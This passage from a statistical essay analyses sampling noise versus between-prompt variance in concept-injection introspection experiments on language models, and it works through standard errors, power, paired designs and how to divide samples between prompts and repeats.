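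Grouping prompts also changes what the average means, because each group counts equally regardless of size. On one test, the plain average was 31%. Two automatic groupings gave 26% and 25%, and grouping by human labels gave 20%, which was outside the uncertainty ranges of both automatic results. At least in this case, those ranges were too narrow to account for uncertainty about how to group the prompts.

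A list of concepts for injection could have the same problem, since testing "bread", "cake" and "flour" may give little more information than testing "bread" alone. But concepts with similar meanings don't necessarily have similar success rates, so it would be better to check whether they do than to assume it.

Other researchers extend the model in different directions:

- *Don't Pass@k* (2025) replaces the Beta distribution with a Dirichlet distribution, which handles more than two outcomes. This would suit experiments with labels such as refusal, partial compliance and full compliance.
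- Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, group tasks into domains and subdomains, so that results on one kind of coding task also inform the estimate for another. They repeat the calculation with a whole set of priors and report the range of answers, which shows how much the conclusion depends on the prior.
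- HiBayES, an earlier framework that they describe, uses mixed models of the kind above and shares information between groups of tasks.

### Where the model breaks down

The model requires responses to the same prompt to be independent once θ is fixed. This is reasonable if each response starts in a fresh session with new random numbers. Reusing one seed for all ten samples would be an extreme violation, because the ten responses would be nearly identical. Every observed rate would then be close to 0 or 100%, and sampling noise would look like a difference between prompts. Zhou and colleagues note that a company's servers could cause a milder violation by storing and reusing results or by changing during the experiment. They could not check for this in their own data. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues restrict their method to fresh sessions, because an agent's outcomes depend on each other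 when it carries memory between tasks.

A Beta distribution also can't describe every pattern of θ. It can have one hump or pile up at one or both ends, but it can't have two humps in the middle or a group of prompts at exactly zero. If a third of prompts have θ = 0.6 and the rest have θ = 0, fitting the mean and variance gives Beta(0.2, 0.8). With 50 prompts and ten samples each, the fitted model predicts 27 prompts with no successes and nearly 2 with ten out of ten, while the true numbers would average 33 and 0.1. Comparing predicted and observed counts is an easy way to check the fit. Wang suggests treating the questions that every model fails as a separate group with θ = 0.

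Even when a Beta distribution fits, it may not predict better than a simpler method. Zhou and colleagues fitted the distribution to half of their problems and used it to predict the share of the other half that a model would pass in all five attempts. The average error was 7.9 percentage points, compared with 7.7 when they assumed that both halves would have the same share.

When failures have different causes, it can help to model them in two steps. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* first records whether each run succeeds, then analyses the scores of the successful runs. It warns that analysing only successful runs can bias the variance estimate, because the runs are selected by their outcome, so it reports results with and without the failed runs. A concept-injection study could similarly model whether a response is coherent, then whether a coherent response names the concept. Detection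 rates that exclude incoherent responses raise the same concern about selection.

Judge errors change θ. Kher and colleagues note that when a judge's verdicts vary, θ describes the whole system of model and judge. Suppose one prompt in five always works and the rest never do, but the judge gives the wrong verdict 5% of the time, independently for each response. The θ values would then appear to be 0.95 and 0.05, and the between-prompt share would fall from 100% to 73%. If the judge instead makes the same mistake on every response to a given prompt, the error looks like a real difference between prompts. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) warns against applying statistics directly to raw judge scores, and neither the Beta model nor the mixed model corrects those scores.

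Finally, θ is specific to one temperature and one wording of the prompt. In Wang's comparisons of models on CRUXEval, a benchmark about predicting what code does, differences between questions contributed most of the variance at T = 0.2, while sampling contributed most at T = 0.8. The total variance was similar at both temperatures, as in the five-prompt example.

Differences in wording count as differences between prompts if each concept has its own wording, but as sampling noise if an experimenter varies the wording from sample to sample and pools the results for each concept. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* has a mild form of this pooling, since its 100 trials per concept combine ten slightly different prompts. With several samples of each wording, an experimenter can add a third level to the model and estimate the effect of wording separately.

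## Concept injection and how much of its inconsistency is sampling

Lindsey's 20% success rate comes from about one response per concept, which is too few to show how much of the inconsistency comes from sampling. A later study of Gemma3-27B collected 100 responses per concept. Its results suggest that differences between concepts account for roughly 40% to 50% of the variance between single trials, and that sampling, the judge and small changes in wording account for the rest.

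### Fifty trials on a list of fifty words

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey tried injection strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8 at layers throughout each Claude model. Claude Opus 4.1 did best at a layer about two thirds of the way through the network, where strengths 2 and 4 worked about equally well and the model succeeded on about 20% of trials. In 100 control trials with no injection, it never claimed to detect one. A model with a true false-positive rate of 3% would also produce no false positives in 100 trials about one time in twenty, so false positives are rare but may not be absent.

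Lindsey picked the concepts for each set of 50 trials at random, but the appendix doesn't specify whether a word could repeat. If words could not repeat, every concept had exactly one response, and the results contain no information about how θ varies between concepts. If they could, about 18 words would have had no response, 19 would have had one and 13 would have had two or more, giving about 25 pairs of responses to the same concept. Those pairs could distinguish the two extreme cases, in which every concept works one time in five or one concept in five always works, but they could not give a useful estimate of anything in between.

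The design is better suited to estimating an average and comparing it across layers, models or prompts, though 50 trials give wide error bars. In one variant of the prompt, Lindsey invited the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. This removes a possible reason for false claims, since the model can now mention the concept without reporting an injection. The detection rate was 18% over 50 trials, with a 95% confidence interval from about 10% to 31%. Lindsey calls this similar to the original result, which is fair, but a comparison of two sets of 50 trials would usually miss a real difference of ten percentage points.

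The 20% figure may also be slightly too high, because it is the best result from many combinations of layer and strength. If four combinations all had a true rate of 15%, their highest score would average about 20%. The 18% from a separate set of trials is some evidence that the inflation is small.

Readers can't check the 20% against the transcripts in the paper, since those come from greedy decoding. Greedy decoding does prevent anyone from generating many responses and quoting the best one, but Lindsey acknowledges that the concepts and strengths for the opening examples were not chosen at random.

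Some evidence suggests that results depend on the concept. Lindsey tested 50 words from each of five categories on Opus 4.1, and the model had some success in every category but did best on abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". This can show a difference between categories, but not whether "justice" works every time or only somewhat more often than "pencils".

### Five hundred concepts with a hundred trials each

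*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* has much better data for this purpose. It uses Lindsey's 50 concepts and 450 others, with 100 trials per concept at T = 1. Gemma3-27B reported an injection on 38.2% of trials on average, and the median rate across concepts was 30%.

These rates aren't directly comparable with Lindsey's 20%, because a detection here only requires the model to claim that it noticed something, while Lindsey also required it to name the right concept. When Gemma detected an injection, it named the concept 47% of the time for concepts with low detection rates and 66% of the time for those with rates of 90% or more. It would therefore meet Lindsey's criterion on between 18% and 25% of trials, close to the rate for Opus 4.1.

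The paper doesn't divide the variance into sampling and differences between concepts, but its published figures allow a rough calculation. Suppose first that every concept had θ = 0.382. The standard deviation of the observed rates would be

√(0.382 × 0.618 / 100) = 0.049

or about 5 percentage points, and nearly every concept would score between 24% and 53%. The chance of any given concept scoring zero would be 0.618^100, which is about 10^−21. Yet 63 concepts scored exactly zero.

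The table compares the real results with this assumption and with a Beta(0.382, 0.618) distribution. That distribution has the form Beta(p, 1 − p), which Wang found fits benchmark accuracy well. The last two columns are calculated from the 38.2% average and do not appear in the paper.

| | Observed | If every θ = 0.382 | If θ follows Beta(0.382, 0.618) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median detection rate | 30% | 38% | 29% |
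| Concepts at exactly 0% | 63 | 0 | 59 |
| Concepts at 32% or more | 242 | about 460 | 241 |
| Concepts at 90% or more | 55 | 0 | 62 |

The Beta distribution matches the observed counts surprisingly well, given that only its average is set from the data. For any distribution of this form, half of the variance between single trials comes from differences between concepts. Beta distributions with the same average but other shares fit much worse. One with a 40% share would predict about 30 concepts at zero, and one with a 60% share about 97.

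It is also possible to calculate a minimum share without assuming a Beta distribution. The paper divides its concepts into 242 "success" concepts, with detection rates of at least 32%, and 258 "failure" concepts. In a separate experiment, the first group had an average detection rate of 66.1% and the second 8.8%. The variance between the two groups is therefore

0.484 × 0.516 × (0.661 − 0.088)² = 0.082

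where 0.484 and 0.516 are the groups' shares of the 500 concepts. The total variance of a single trial with these averages is 0.232, so the gap between the groups accounts for about 35% of it. This leaves out all differences within each group. Allowing for the 63 concepts at zero and the 55 at 90% or more raises the minimum to about 39%.

Because the group averages come from a different experiment than the main results, they imply an overall rate of 36.5% instead of 38.2%. Using the averages from a companion experiment, 65.3% and 9.2% for the same groups, would lower the first minimum from 35% to 34%, so the discrepancy hardly matters here.

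Sampling can therefore account for at most about 60% of the variance in Gemma's detections, and probably nearer half. Even that is an upper limit, because the variance not explained by differences between concepts also includes inconsistent verdicts from the judge and any effect of the trial number in the prompt. Calculating the exact share due to differences between concepts requires only the 500 detection rates, which another group with enough computing power could regenerate using the paper's public code and concept list.

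The split would probably differ under Lindsey's stricter test. Even when Gemma detects a concept every time, some trials can fail because the model names the wrong word, which adds variation within each concept. If the naming rate rose steadily from 47% to 66% with the detection rate, and did not otherwise differ between concepts, the between-concept share would fall from 50% to a little under 30%. Some concepts are presumably easier to name than others, which would push the share back up. Claude Opus 4.1 is also a different model, so the Gemma estimate is at best a rough guide to how much of the inconsistency in Lindsey's results comes from sampling.

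### What the difference between concepts depends on

Since sampling can't explain the large gaps between concepts, it makes sense to look for their cause inside the model. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* starts with the steering vectors themselves. A ridge regression, which is a linear prediction method that keeps its coefficients small, explained 44% of the variance in detection rates for concepts left out of the fitting. Using the activity of 4,500 features in later layers raised this to 62%. (A feature here is a pattern that a separately trained network picks out from the model's computation.)

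Nearly all of the unexplained 56% in the first result comes from real differences between concepts, because with 100 trials per concept, sampling contributes only about 1% of the variance in the observed rates. In single trials, concepts account for only about half of the variance, so the steering vector would explain about a fifth of the total variance. If the researchers had run each concept once, the same relationship would have looked less than half as strong, and they might have given up on it.

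Sampling noise also has little effect on which concepts are classified as successes or failures. If θ follows the Beta distribution above, only about 13 of the 500 concepts would fall on the wrong side of the 32% threshold with 100 trials per concept.

The researchers then tested whether the vectors cause the difference. They subtracted the average steering vector for failure concepts from the average for success concepts to get a direction that separates the two groups. They split each concept's vector into its component along this direction and the remainder, then swapped one part at a time with the matching part from a random concept in the other group.

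| Steering vector | Detection rate for success concepts | Detection rate for failure concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 66.1% | 8.8% |
| Component along the direction swapped | 39.0% | 34.2% |
| Everything else swapped | 44.4% | 32.8% |

Either swap changed the average rate by more than 20 points, with no change to the decoder. This is much stronger evidence than the regression because it shows that changing the injected vector changes the probability of detection. Both parts of the vector matter about equally, so no single direction accounts for all of the difference.

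A related experiment helps explain why so many concepts have intermediate rates. The researchers started with the average failure vector and gradually added the difference between the two groups. The detection rate rose along an S-shaped curve and reached 50% at about 1.15 times the full difference. The logistic formula for a yes-or-no answer gives the same kind of curve, so the outcome depends on sampling for concepts on the steep part and hardly at all for those at either end.

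The concepts that succeed differ between models. Gemma tends to detect vivid, concrete things such as garlic, thunderstorms and scorpions, whereas Opus 4.1 did best on abstract nouns. Gemma's 63 failures include irony, karma and scepticism, but also pillows, silk and mirrors, so a concrete concept is not always detected. The two studies use different success criteria, which may explain some of the difference. Still, a concept with a high θ in one model may not have a high θ in another.

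### Trial numbers

The Gemma study used ten different trial numbers in the prompt across the 100 trials for each concept. Detection rates rose slightly as the trial number increased, but the ranking of concepts by detection rate stayed similar, with an average rank correlation of 0.88 between trial numbers (1 would mean identical rankings).

Sampling alone could produce most of the gap between 0.88 and 1. With ten responses per concept at each trial number, two sets of observed rates would not agree perfectly even if the trial number had no effect. If half of the variance comes from concepts, the expected correlation between the two sets is

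0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5/10) = 0.91

which is only slightly higher than the reported figure. Changing the number from 1 to 10 therefore seems to have very little effect on which concepts work.

The same formula gives a second estimate of how much of the variance comes from concepts. If the trial number has no effect, a correlation of 0.88 implies a share of about 42%, compared with 50% from the Beta distribution. This estimate is approximate because it treats a rank correlation as an ordinary one, but it is reassuring that two different parts of the results give similar answers.

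Higher trial numbers can produce very different results. On "Trial 30", for example, the model falsely reported apples. Resampling the same prompt would not have shown that the wording was the cause, because the model would have kept reporting apples. The study's 0% false-positive rate applies only to trial numbers 1 to 10, and someone who used "Trial 30" throughout would have reached a very different conclusion about the model.

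### Larger changes to the question

Changes to the rest of the prompt can affect results much more than the trial number. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* compares seven prompt versions on Gemma3-27B and Qwen3-235B. With the original prompt, a version that offered another topic, and one that told the model to be conservative, neither model made false claims and both had moderate detection rates. When the prompt required a rigid "Detection: Yes/No" format, Gemma's detection rate dropped but Qwen's did not. When the prompt asked whether the model noticed anything unusual without explaining the experiment, both models made more false claims and fewer correct ones.

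Lindsey found something similar with the question "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" Opus 4.1 answered yes 20% of the time without an injection and 42% of the time with one, but only 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had recognised the injection. If the original prompt gave ten successes in 50 trials, sampling noise alone would produce a gap as large as ten versus two only about 3% of the time. This small experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that the explanation in the original prompt helps the model succeed.

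Lederman and Mahowald tested wording most thoroughly. They injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B and collected one response for each combination of concept, layer and strength, for a total of 61,575 responses from Qwen and 26,272 from Llama. The table gives their rates among coherent responses, averaged over strengths.

| Model | Detection, worst to best layer | Correct concept named, worst to best layer | False positives without injection |
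|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 3.6% to 53.9% | 1.3% to 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3% to 31.7% | 0.7% to 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

The replication broadly supports Lindsey's result, although its control samples are small. Even if the true false-positive rate were almost 10%, there would be a one-in-twenty chance of seeing no false positives in 30 control trials. The averages under injection are much more precise, so the large differences between layers are real. But each combination of concept, layer and strength was sampled only once, so a map of which concepts work at which layer would contain a lot of sampling noise.

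Their control questions show why they call the experiment "highly prompt-sensitive". These questions kept the same structure, including the statement that half of the trials were controls, but asked about something else. At layer 30 and strength 6, Qwen claimed to feel that it had hands on 29% of trials. It also agreed on 16.3% of coherent trials that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow, although it always denied this when nothing was injected. Both rates were below the detection rate for the real question at the same layer and strength. At many other layers, however, Qwen was as likely to report an injection in a different model, described in a transcript, as in itself. Whether an injection simply makes "yes" more likely is a separate question from how noisy the answers are, but the success rate clearly depends on the exact question asked.

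Changing one word of the conversation also had a large effect. In the standard prompt, the model's first reply is "Ok." When Lederman and Mahowald replaced it with the name of the injected concept, Qwen's rate of correct identification at layer 35 rose from 6.1% to 23.8%. This is unsurprising, since the answer was now in the text, but detection rose too, by as much as 11.4 points at one layer. Even with the concept's name in the conversation, neither model claimed to detect an injection in the control trials.

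The wrong guesses were far from random. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong identifications, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21.3%. With no injection, Qwen's probability of saying "apple" was 97% after "Name a word", 21% after "Say a word" and 2.4% after "Pick a random word". Those three requests mean almost the same thing to a person, and sampling does not cause the differences in probability. An experimenter who pooled responses to all three would see "apple" in some trials and not in others, and could easily mistake an effect of wording for chance.

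Chance seems to affect detection and identification at different points in the response. For one layer and strength, Lederman and Mahowald had a judge read Qwen's responses one word at a time. In a substantial share of them, the first token determined whether the model claimed a detection. Wrong concepts appeared after about 12 words, while correct ones appeared after about 15 words when the injection was at layer 20 and 43 words when it was at layer 35. After a response begins with "Yes", the model therefore still samples many tokens before the response passes or fails Lindsey's criterion.

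For this timing experiment, the researchers repeated the test four more times at four layers and two strengths, giving five responses per concept in each of the eight settings. They used the repeats to measure when the guesses appear. The same responses would be enough to estimate how much of Qwen's inconsistency comes from differences between the 821 concepts when layer, strength and wording are held fixed.

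## How many prompts and how many samples per condition

The number of prompts and samples an experiment needs depends on the claim it has to support. If the claim is only that an intervention works on 50 specific prompts, drawing more samples from each one can make the result as precise as needed. A claim that the intervention works on prompts of that kind also covers untested prompts, so it needs more prompts to support it. Readers probably interpret most steering results as the broader claim, whether or not the experiment supports it.

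### The standard error with repeated samples

The standard error (SE) of an estimate is how much it would typically vary if someone repeated the whole experiment. Suppose an experimenter picks N prompts at random, samples each one K times and averages the results. With B for the between-prompt variance and W for the within-prompt variance, the standard error for prompts of this kind is given by

SE² = (B + W/K) / N

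Averaging K samples per prompt divides the sampling variance, W, by K but doesn't change the variance between prompts, B. Averaging over N prompts then divides both by N. For a claim about only these particular prompts, B doesn't contribute to the standard error, so SE² = W/(NK).

With 50 prompts, ten samples each, a mean success rate of 0.2, and B = W = 0.08, as in the Beta(0.2, 0.8) example, the standard error for a claim about prompts of this kind in general is √((0.08 + 0.008)/50), or 4.2 percentage points. Treating the 500 responses as independent would give √(0.16/500), or 1.8 points, and a 95% interval of 16.5% to 23.5% instead of about 12% to 28%. The 500 responses give about as much precision as 91 independent ones. For a claim about these 50 prompts alone, the standard error is 1.3 points, so 1.8 is too high.

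| Samples per prompt (N = 50) | SE for prompts of this kind | SE for these 50 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 4.2 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 0.4 |

Going from 10 to 100 samples per prompt takes 4,500 more responses and lowers the standard error for prompts of this kind by only 0.2 points. No value of K can bring it below √(B/N), which is 4.0 points here. Adding 50 new prompts with 10 samples each instead takes 500 more responses and lowers the standard error to 3.0 points.

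This is textbook statistics, but language-model researchers were slow to use it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, complained that the field mostly reported the highest score in bold without testing whether the lead could be due to chance. He recommended averaging the samples for each question, then calculating the standard error from those averages, and warned against pooling all the answers as if they were independent.

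Similar prompts cause the same problem as repeated samples. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found a standard error of 0.44 points without accounting for the shared passages and 1.34 after accounting for them. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) estimates uncertainty by resampling whole questions, each with all its paraphrases. It also cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. The standard error in the 50-prompt example is too small by a similar amount, 57%.

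### Dividing a fixed number of responses

With the same variances and a budget of 500 responses, spreading the responses over more prompts always lowers the standard error for prompts of this kind.

| Prompts × samples | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 50 × 10 | 4.2 |
| 100 × 5 | 3.1 |
| 250 × 2 | 2.2 |
| 500 × 1 | 1.8 |

*Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives the same rule for a different measurement: one response per prompt is best if new prompts require no extra resources. But as in the Beta model, one response per prompt gives no information about how much of the variance comes from sampling. Using two responses per prompt raises the standard error by 22% but makes that share measurable, which seems worthwhile in a study of inconsistency.

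The rule changes when new prompts are expensive, for example because a person has to write and check each one. If preparing a prompt costs as much as c responses, the best number of samples per prompt is

K = √(c × W/B)

With c = 9 and equal variances, K is 3. A budget equivalent to 600 responses then covers 50 prompts with three samples each, which gives a standard error of 4.6 points. The standard error would be 5.2 points with one sample each on 60 prompts, and 5.3 points with ten samples each on 31 prompts. In concept injection, c is close to zero because Lindsey's method needs one forward pass to record the activations for a new concept, while a single 100-token response takes about a hundred passes and a call to the judge.

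An experimenter may also have model calls left after using every available prompt. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) compared ways to divide a budget of model calls between questions, wordings and repeats on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance in the estimated score, so the best plan was to use all 200 available questions first and then add new wordings. The naive option was to repeat each call three times with the same wording.

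Sometimes the claim is about a fixed list, but the experimenter can test only part of it. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) analyses this case for benchmarks. Under standard sampling theory, picking N prompts at random from a list of N₀ multiplies B by (1 − N/N₀). Testing 50 of 500 concepts ten times each therefore gives a standard error of 4.0 points for the whole list, only slightly below the 4.2 for an unlimited supply of concepts.

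When estimating the average over a fixed list of prompts, taking more samples from the prompts whose results vary most is more efficient than sampling all prompts equally. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) proposes running a small pilot, then allocating further samples in proportion to each question's estimated standard deviation. For yes-or-no outcomes, a prompt with θ = 0.5 should get 2.3 times as many samples as one with θ = 0.05. Under Beta(0.2, 0.8), this would reduce the variance by about 41% compared with equal sampling if the experimenter knew every θ in advance. A real pilot would reduce it less. A prompt that fails in every pilot sample has an estimated standard deviation of zero and would get no more samples, so it is safer to use shrunken rates. The final estimate has to average the prompts' rates, because pooling the responses would give more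 weight to prompts with more samples.

### Intervals for small counts

The usual 95% interval is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve. The interval works badly for small samples and for rates near 0 or 100%. For example, if every trial fails, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval has zero width.

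Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested several kinds of interval on simulated results from 3 to 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either the Wilson interval or the Beta distribution that follows from a uniform prior. For k successes in n independent trials, the Wilson interval is

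(k + z²/2 ± z√(k(n − k)/n + z²/4)) / (n + z²)

with z = 1.96 for 95%.

| Successes | Usual interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 28% |
| 0 of 100 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.7% |
| 2 of 100 | −0.7% to 4.7% | 0.6% to 7.0% |
| 10 of 50 | 8.9% to 31.1% | 11.2% to 33.0% |

When none of n trials succeeds, the rule of three sets the upper 95% limit on the true rate p at about 3/n. All n trials fail with probability (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Lindsey's zero false positives in 100 control trials therefore allow a true rate of up to about 3%. (Wilson's limit is higher because it leaves 2.5% on each side instead of 5% on one side.) The rule is slightly too cautious for small n. For zero successes in ten trials, it gives a limit of 30%, but the exact limit is 26%.

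All these intervals assume independent trials. If 100 control trials consist of ten prompts with ten samples each, they may provide only as much information about new prompts as ten independent trials. A rough fix is to use the effective number of trials in Wilson's formula. The 50 prompts with ten samples each are equivalent to 91 independent trials, so an observed rate of 20% has an interval of 13% to 29%. Bowyer and colleagues would probably consider this fix inadequate for experiments with few prompts. When they simulated small sets of questions divided into groups of related questions, only a Bayesian model that included the groups gave intervals with the right coverage.

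### How many trials it takes to detect a change

Power is the probability that an experiment detects an effect of a given size. Researchers often aim for 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level. For a rise from p₁ to p₂, with average p̄, each condition then needs about

n = (1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₂ − p₁)²

independent trials.

| Without the intervention | With the intervention | Trials per condition |
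|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 435 |
| 5% | 20% | 76 |
| 20% | 30% | 294 |
| 20% | 40% | 82 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many trials. These numbers are far above the one to ten runs Larsen recommended for finding a prompt's most common label.

A researcher can get 76 independent trials by sampling one prompt 76 times, which supports a claim about that prompt, or by sampling 76 prompts once each, which supports a claim about prompts of that kind. Ten samples from each prompt are less efficient. If ρ is the between-prompt share of the variance, the required number of responses grows by a factor of

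1 + (K − 1)ρ

With K = 10 samples per prompt and a within-prompt correlation of ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + (K − 1)ρ = 5.5. If the two conditions use different prompts, each condition therefore needs about 420 responses from 42 prompts, instead of 76 independent trials.

The best result from many layers and strengths, such as Lindsey's 20%, tends to be higher than the true success rate. If an experimenter tries 20 settings with 50 trials each and every true success rate is 5%, the highest observed rate will average about 11%. If none of the settings has any effect and the experimenter tests each one against a control at the 5% significance level, there is a 64% chance that at least one test will be significant.

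Fresh trials at the chosen setting remove this bias. If the claim is about that kind of prompt in general, the trials should also use fresh prompts, because the best layer for the prompts used in the search may not be the best for others. Taking more samples during the search only reduces the bias, so it is better to reserve part of the sampling budget for the fresh trials. Fresh trials are also needed after choosing a prompt wording or a judge's grading rule by seeing which one shows the biggest effect.

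### Comparing conditions on the same prompts

An experimenter should normally run both conditions on the same prompts. Some prompts succeed more often than others with or without the intervention, and subtracting one rate from the other for each prompt removes most of that difference. If Δ is a prompt's true change in success rate, and W₁ and W₀ are the within-prompt variances with and without the intervention, the standard error of the average change is given by

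SE² = (Var(Δ) + (W₁ + W₀)/K) / N

when the conditions use separate random numbers. (Sharing them can reduce the sampling noise further.) Var(Δ) equals Var(θ₁) + Var(θ₀) − 2Cov(θ₁, θ₀), so pairing helps whenever prompts that do well in one condition tend to do well in the other.

The earlier example has five prompts whose margins all rise by 2 logits. If these five types are equally common and each condition has 50 prompts, the average change at T = 1 has the standard errors shown in the table.

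| Samples per prompt and condition | Same 50 prompts | Different prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 4.7 |

With one sample per prompt, pairing hardly helps, because sampling noise is much larger than the differences between prompts that pairing removes. With ten samples per prompt, an unpaired experiment would need 2.4 times as many prompts as a paired one for the same precision.

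Miller also gives a formula for the number of prompts that a paired experiment needs. To detect an average change of d with 80% power, it is

N = 7.85 × (Var(Δ) + (W₁ + W₀)/K) / d²

In his worked example, he says that pairing cuts the variance by a third when two models' success probabilities have a correlation of 0.5 and there is no sampling noise, but his formula gives a half. With that error corrected, and assuming success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, taking ten samples per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference on 198 questions from 12.9 points to 6.8.

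For a quick test with one response per prompt and condition, counting the prompts whose outcome changes is enough. Suppose 12 prompts go from failure to success, 3 go the other way and 35 stay the same. If the intervention had no effect, each of the 15 changes would be equally likely to go in either direction, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would happen 3.5% of the time. Wang shows that this calculation, called the sign test, gives nearly the same answer as the paired standard error or resampling the questions.

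It also helps to run the condition without the intervention twice and compare the two sets of results as if they were different conditions. If the analysis often finds a significant difference between them, something is wrong with the error bars or the set-up. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes a null test of this kind, on two samples of the same model.

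### Wang's measurements of paired noise

Wang measured how much repeated samples help, using more than 100,000 pairs of models on many benchmarks. At temperatures of 0.7 to 1, the noise in the difference between two models was usually larger within prompts than between them. On MATH500, the standard error from differences between questions was typically less than half the standard error from sampling, so those differences contributed less than a fifth of the total variance.

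This is consistent with Zhou and colleagues' finding that differences between problems account for most of a single model's variance. Current models tend to find the same questions hard, probably because they learn from similar data, and comparing two models on the same questions cancels that shared difficulty. The remaining noise comes mostly from sampling, and averaging several samples per question reduces it.

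On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, two models with accuracy near 50% must differ by about 11 points for a significant result without pairing or averaging samples, 8 points with pairing alone, and 2 to 4 points with both. For training runs from the same starting point on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software tasks, the standard error from questions was only about a sixth of that from sampling, so averaging 36 samples reduced the total standard error to roughly a quarter of its single-sample value.

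The same may not hold for interventions. Wang notes that all his data come from tests of correctness, and two models with similar training tend to differ slightly on many questions. An intervention might work nearly every time on some prompts and never on others. Var(Δ) would then be large, and averaging over samples couldn't reduce it.

Concept injection seems to be a case of this. Gemma3-27B made no false claims without an injection, so θ₀ is close to zero for every concept and pairing has nothing to cancel. The change for each concept is then simply its detection rate, and differences between concepts account for around half of the variance. With 500 concepts, the standard error of the average detection rate would be about 1.5 points with 100 samples per concept and 1.9 points with two. Someone who wanted only the average could have used 1,000 responses instead of 50,000. (The larger number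 makes sense for *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, which needed a reliable rate for each concept.)

The example with five margins behaves more like Wang's benchmarks. The same 2-logit push gives Var(Δ) = 0.017, while W₁ + W₀ is 0.288, so averaging over samples helps a great deal. Researchers usually won't know in advance which case they are in, but they can find out by running a pilot with at least two samples per prompt in each condition. As with B, the estimate of Var(Δ) is the variance of the observed changes minus a correction for sampling, which here is (W₁ + W₀)/K.

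Averaging can also make a trivial effect statistically significant. In one of Wang's examples, one model has a 60% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly and another has a 61% chance. One sample per question is too few to detect the difference, but enough samples make it certain, even though it is still only one percentage point. Researchers therefore need to report an effect size with any significant result and decide separately whether it is large enough to matter.

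### Spending further samples on uncertain prompts

To find out which prompts respond, a researcher needs a good estimate of θ for each one. At θ = 0.5, ten samples give a standard error of 16 percentage points, and a 95% interval of plus or minus 10 points takes about 96 samples. Fewer are enough for many prompts. If the question is whether θ is above 0.5, nine successes out of ten almost settle it, while five out of ten leave it completely open.

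Kher and colleagues use this to decide which prompt to sample next. For each prompt, γ is the current probability, under the Beta model, that θ is below the threshold. The uncertainty about how many prompts are above the threshold is the sum of γ(1 − γ) over all prompts. With a uniform prior, a prompt with nine successes out of ten contributes 0.006 to this sum, and one with five out of ten contributes 0.25. The method samples the prompt whose next response should reduce the sum most, then repeats.

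This method needed 43–44% fewer responses than sampling every prompt equally often on the two agent benchmarks, ALFWorld and GAIA, and more than 50% fewer on MT-Bench. With a threshold of 0.95, it saved nothing on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests. The model refused most of these requests nearly every time, and each one needed many samples to confirm that its refusal rate was above 0.95. At thresholds of 0.8 or lower, the method saved 54–84% on the same benchmark. The savings therefore depend on how many prompts have rates near the threshold.

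To compare two systems, Kher and colleagues choose the prompt that should be most informative about both together, then sample both systems on it. In a simulation with an average of half a response per prompt for each system, this method identified the better system in 84% of runs, against 73% for equal sampling. It would also suit experiments that compare results with and without an intervention, because it gives both conditions the same prompts and the same number of samples. Kher and colleagues did not test it on such an experiment.

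Because the method concentrates on prompts near the threshold, the pooled success rate of all its responses is a biased estimate of the average over prompts. Choosing where to sample next is also different from stopping as soon as a result looks significant, which produces more false positives. If there is no real effect, an experimenter who runs an ordinary 5% test at five evenly spaced points during sampling, and stops at the first significant result, will still find one about 14% of the time. The simplest solution is to fix the total budget in advance or use a test designed for repeated checks.

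### Choosing temperature and the number of samples together

Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. In one of his examples, success probabilities on true-or-false questions are spread evenly from 0 to 1 at T = 1, which gives a between-question variance of 1/12. Under greedy decoding every probability becomes 0 or 1, and that variance triples to 1/4. Greedy decoding removes sampling noise that a researcher could have averaged away with more samples per question, but it adds variance between questions that more samples per question can't reduce.

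Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, study language models as stand-ins for people in product tests. They argue that researchers should choose the temperature and K together. A very low temperature can hide real differences in the model's average answers, while a high one adds noise to each answer. Averaging K answers divides that noise by K, so a larger K allows a higher temperature at the same reliability. They base this argument on the formula and did not compare temperatures, since their test on news headlines used only T = 0.7.

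The example with five margins shows the same pattern. The table gives the average effect of the 2-logit push divided by its standard error, for 50 prompts in a paired experiment. Higher numbers mean a clearer result.

| Decoding | K = 1 | K = 10 | K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
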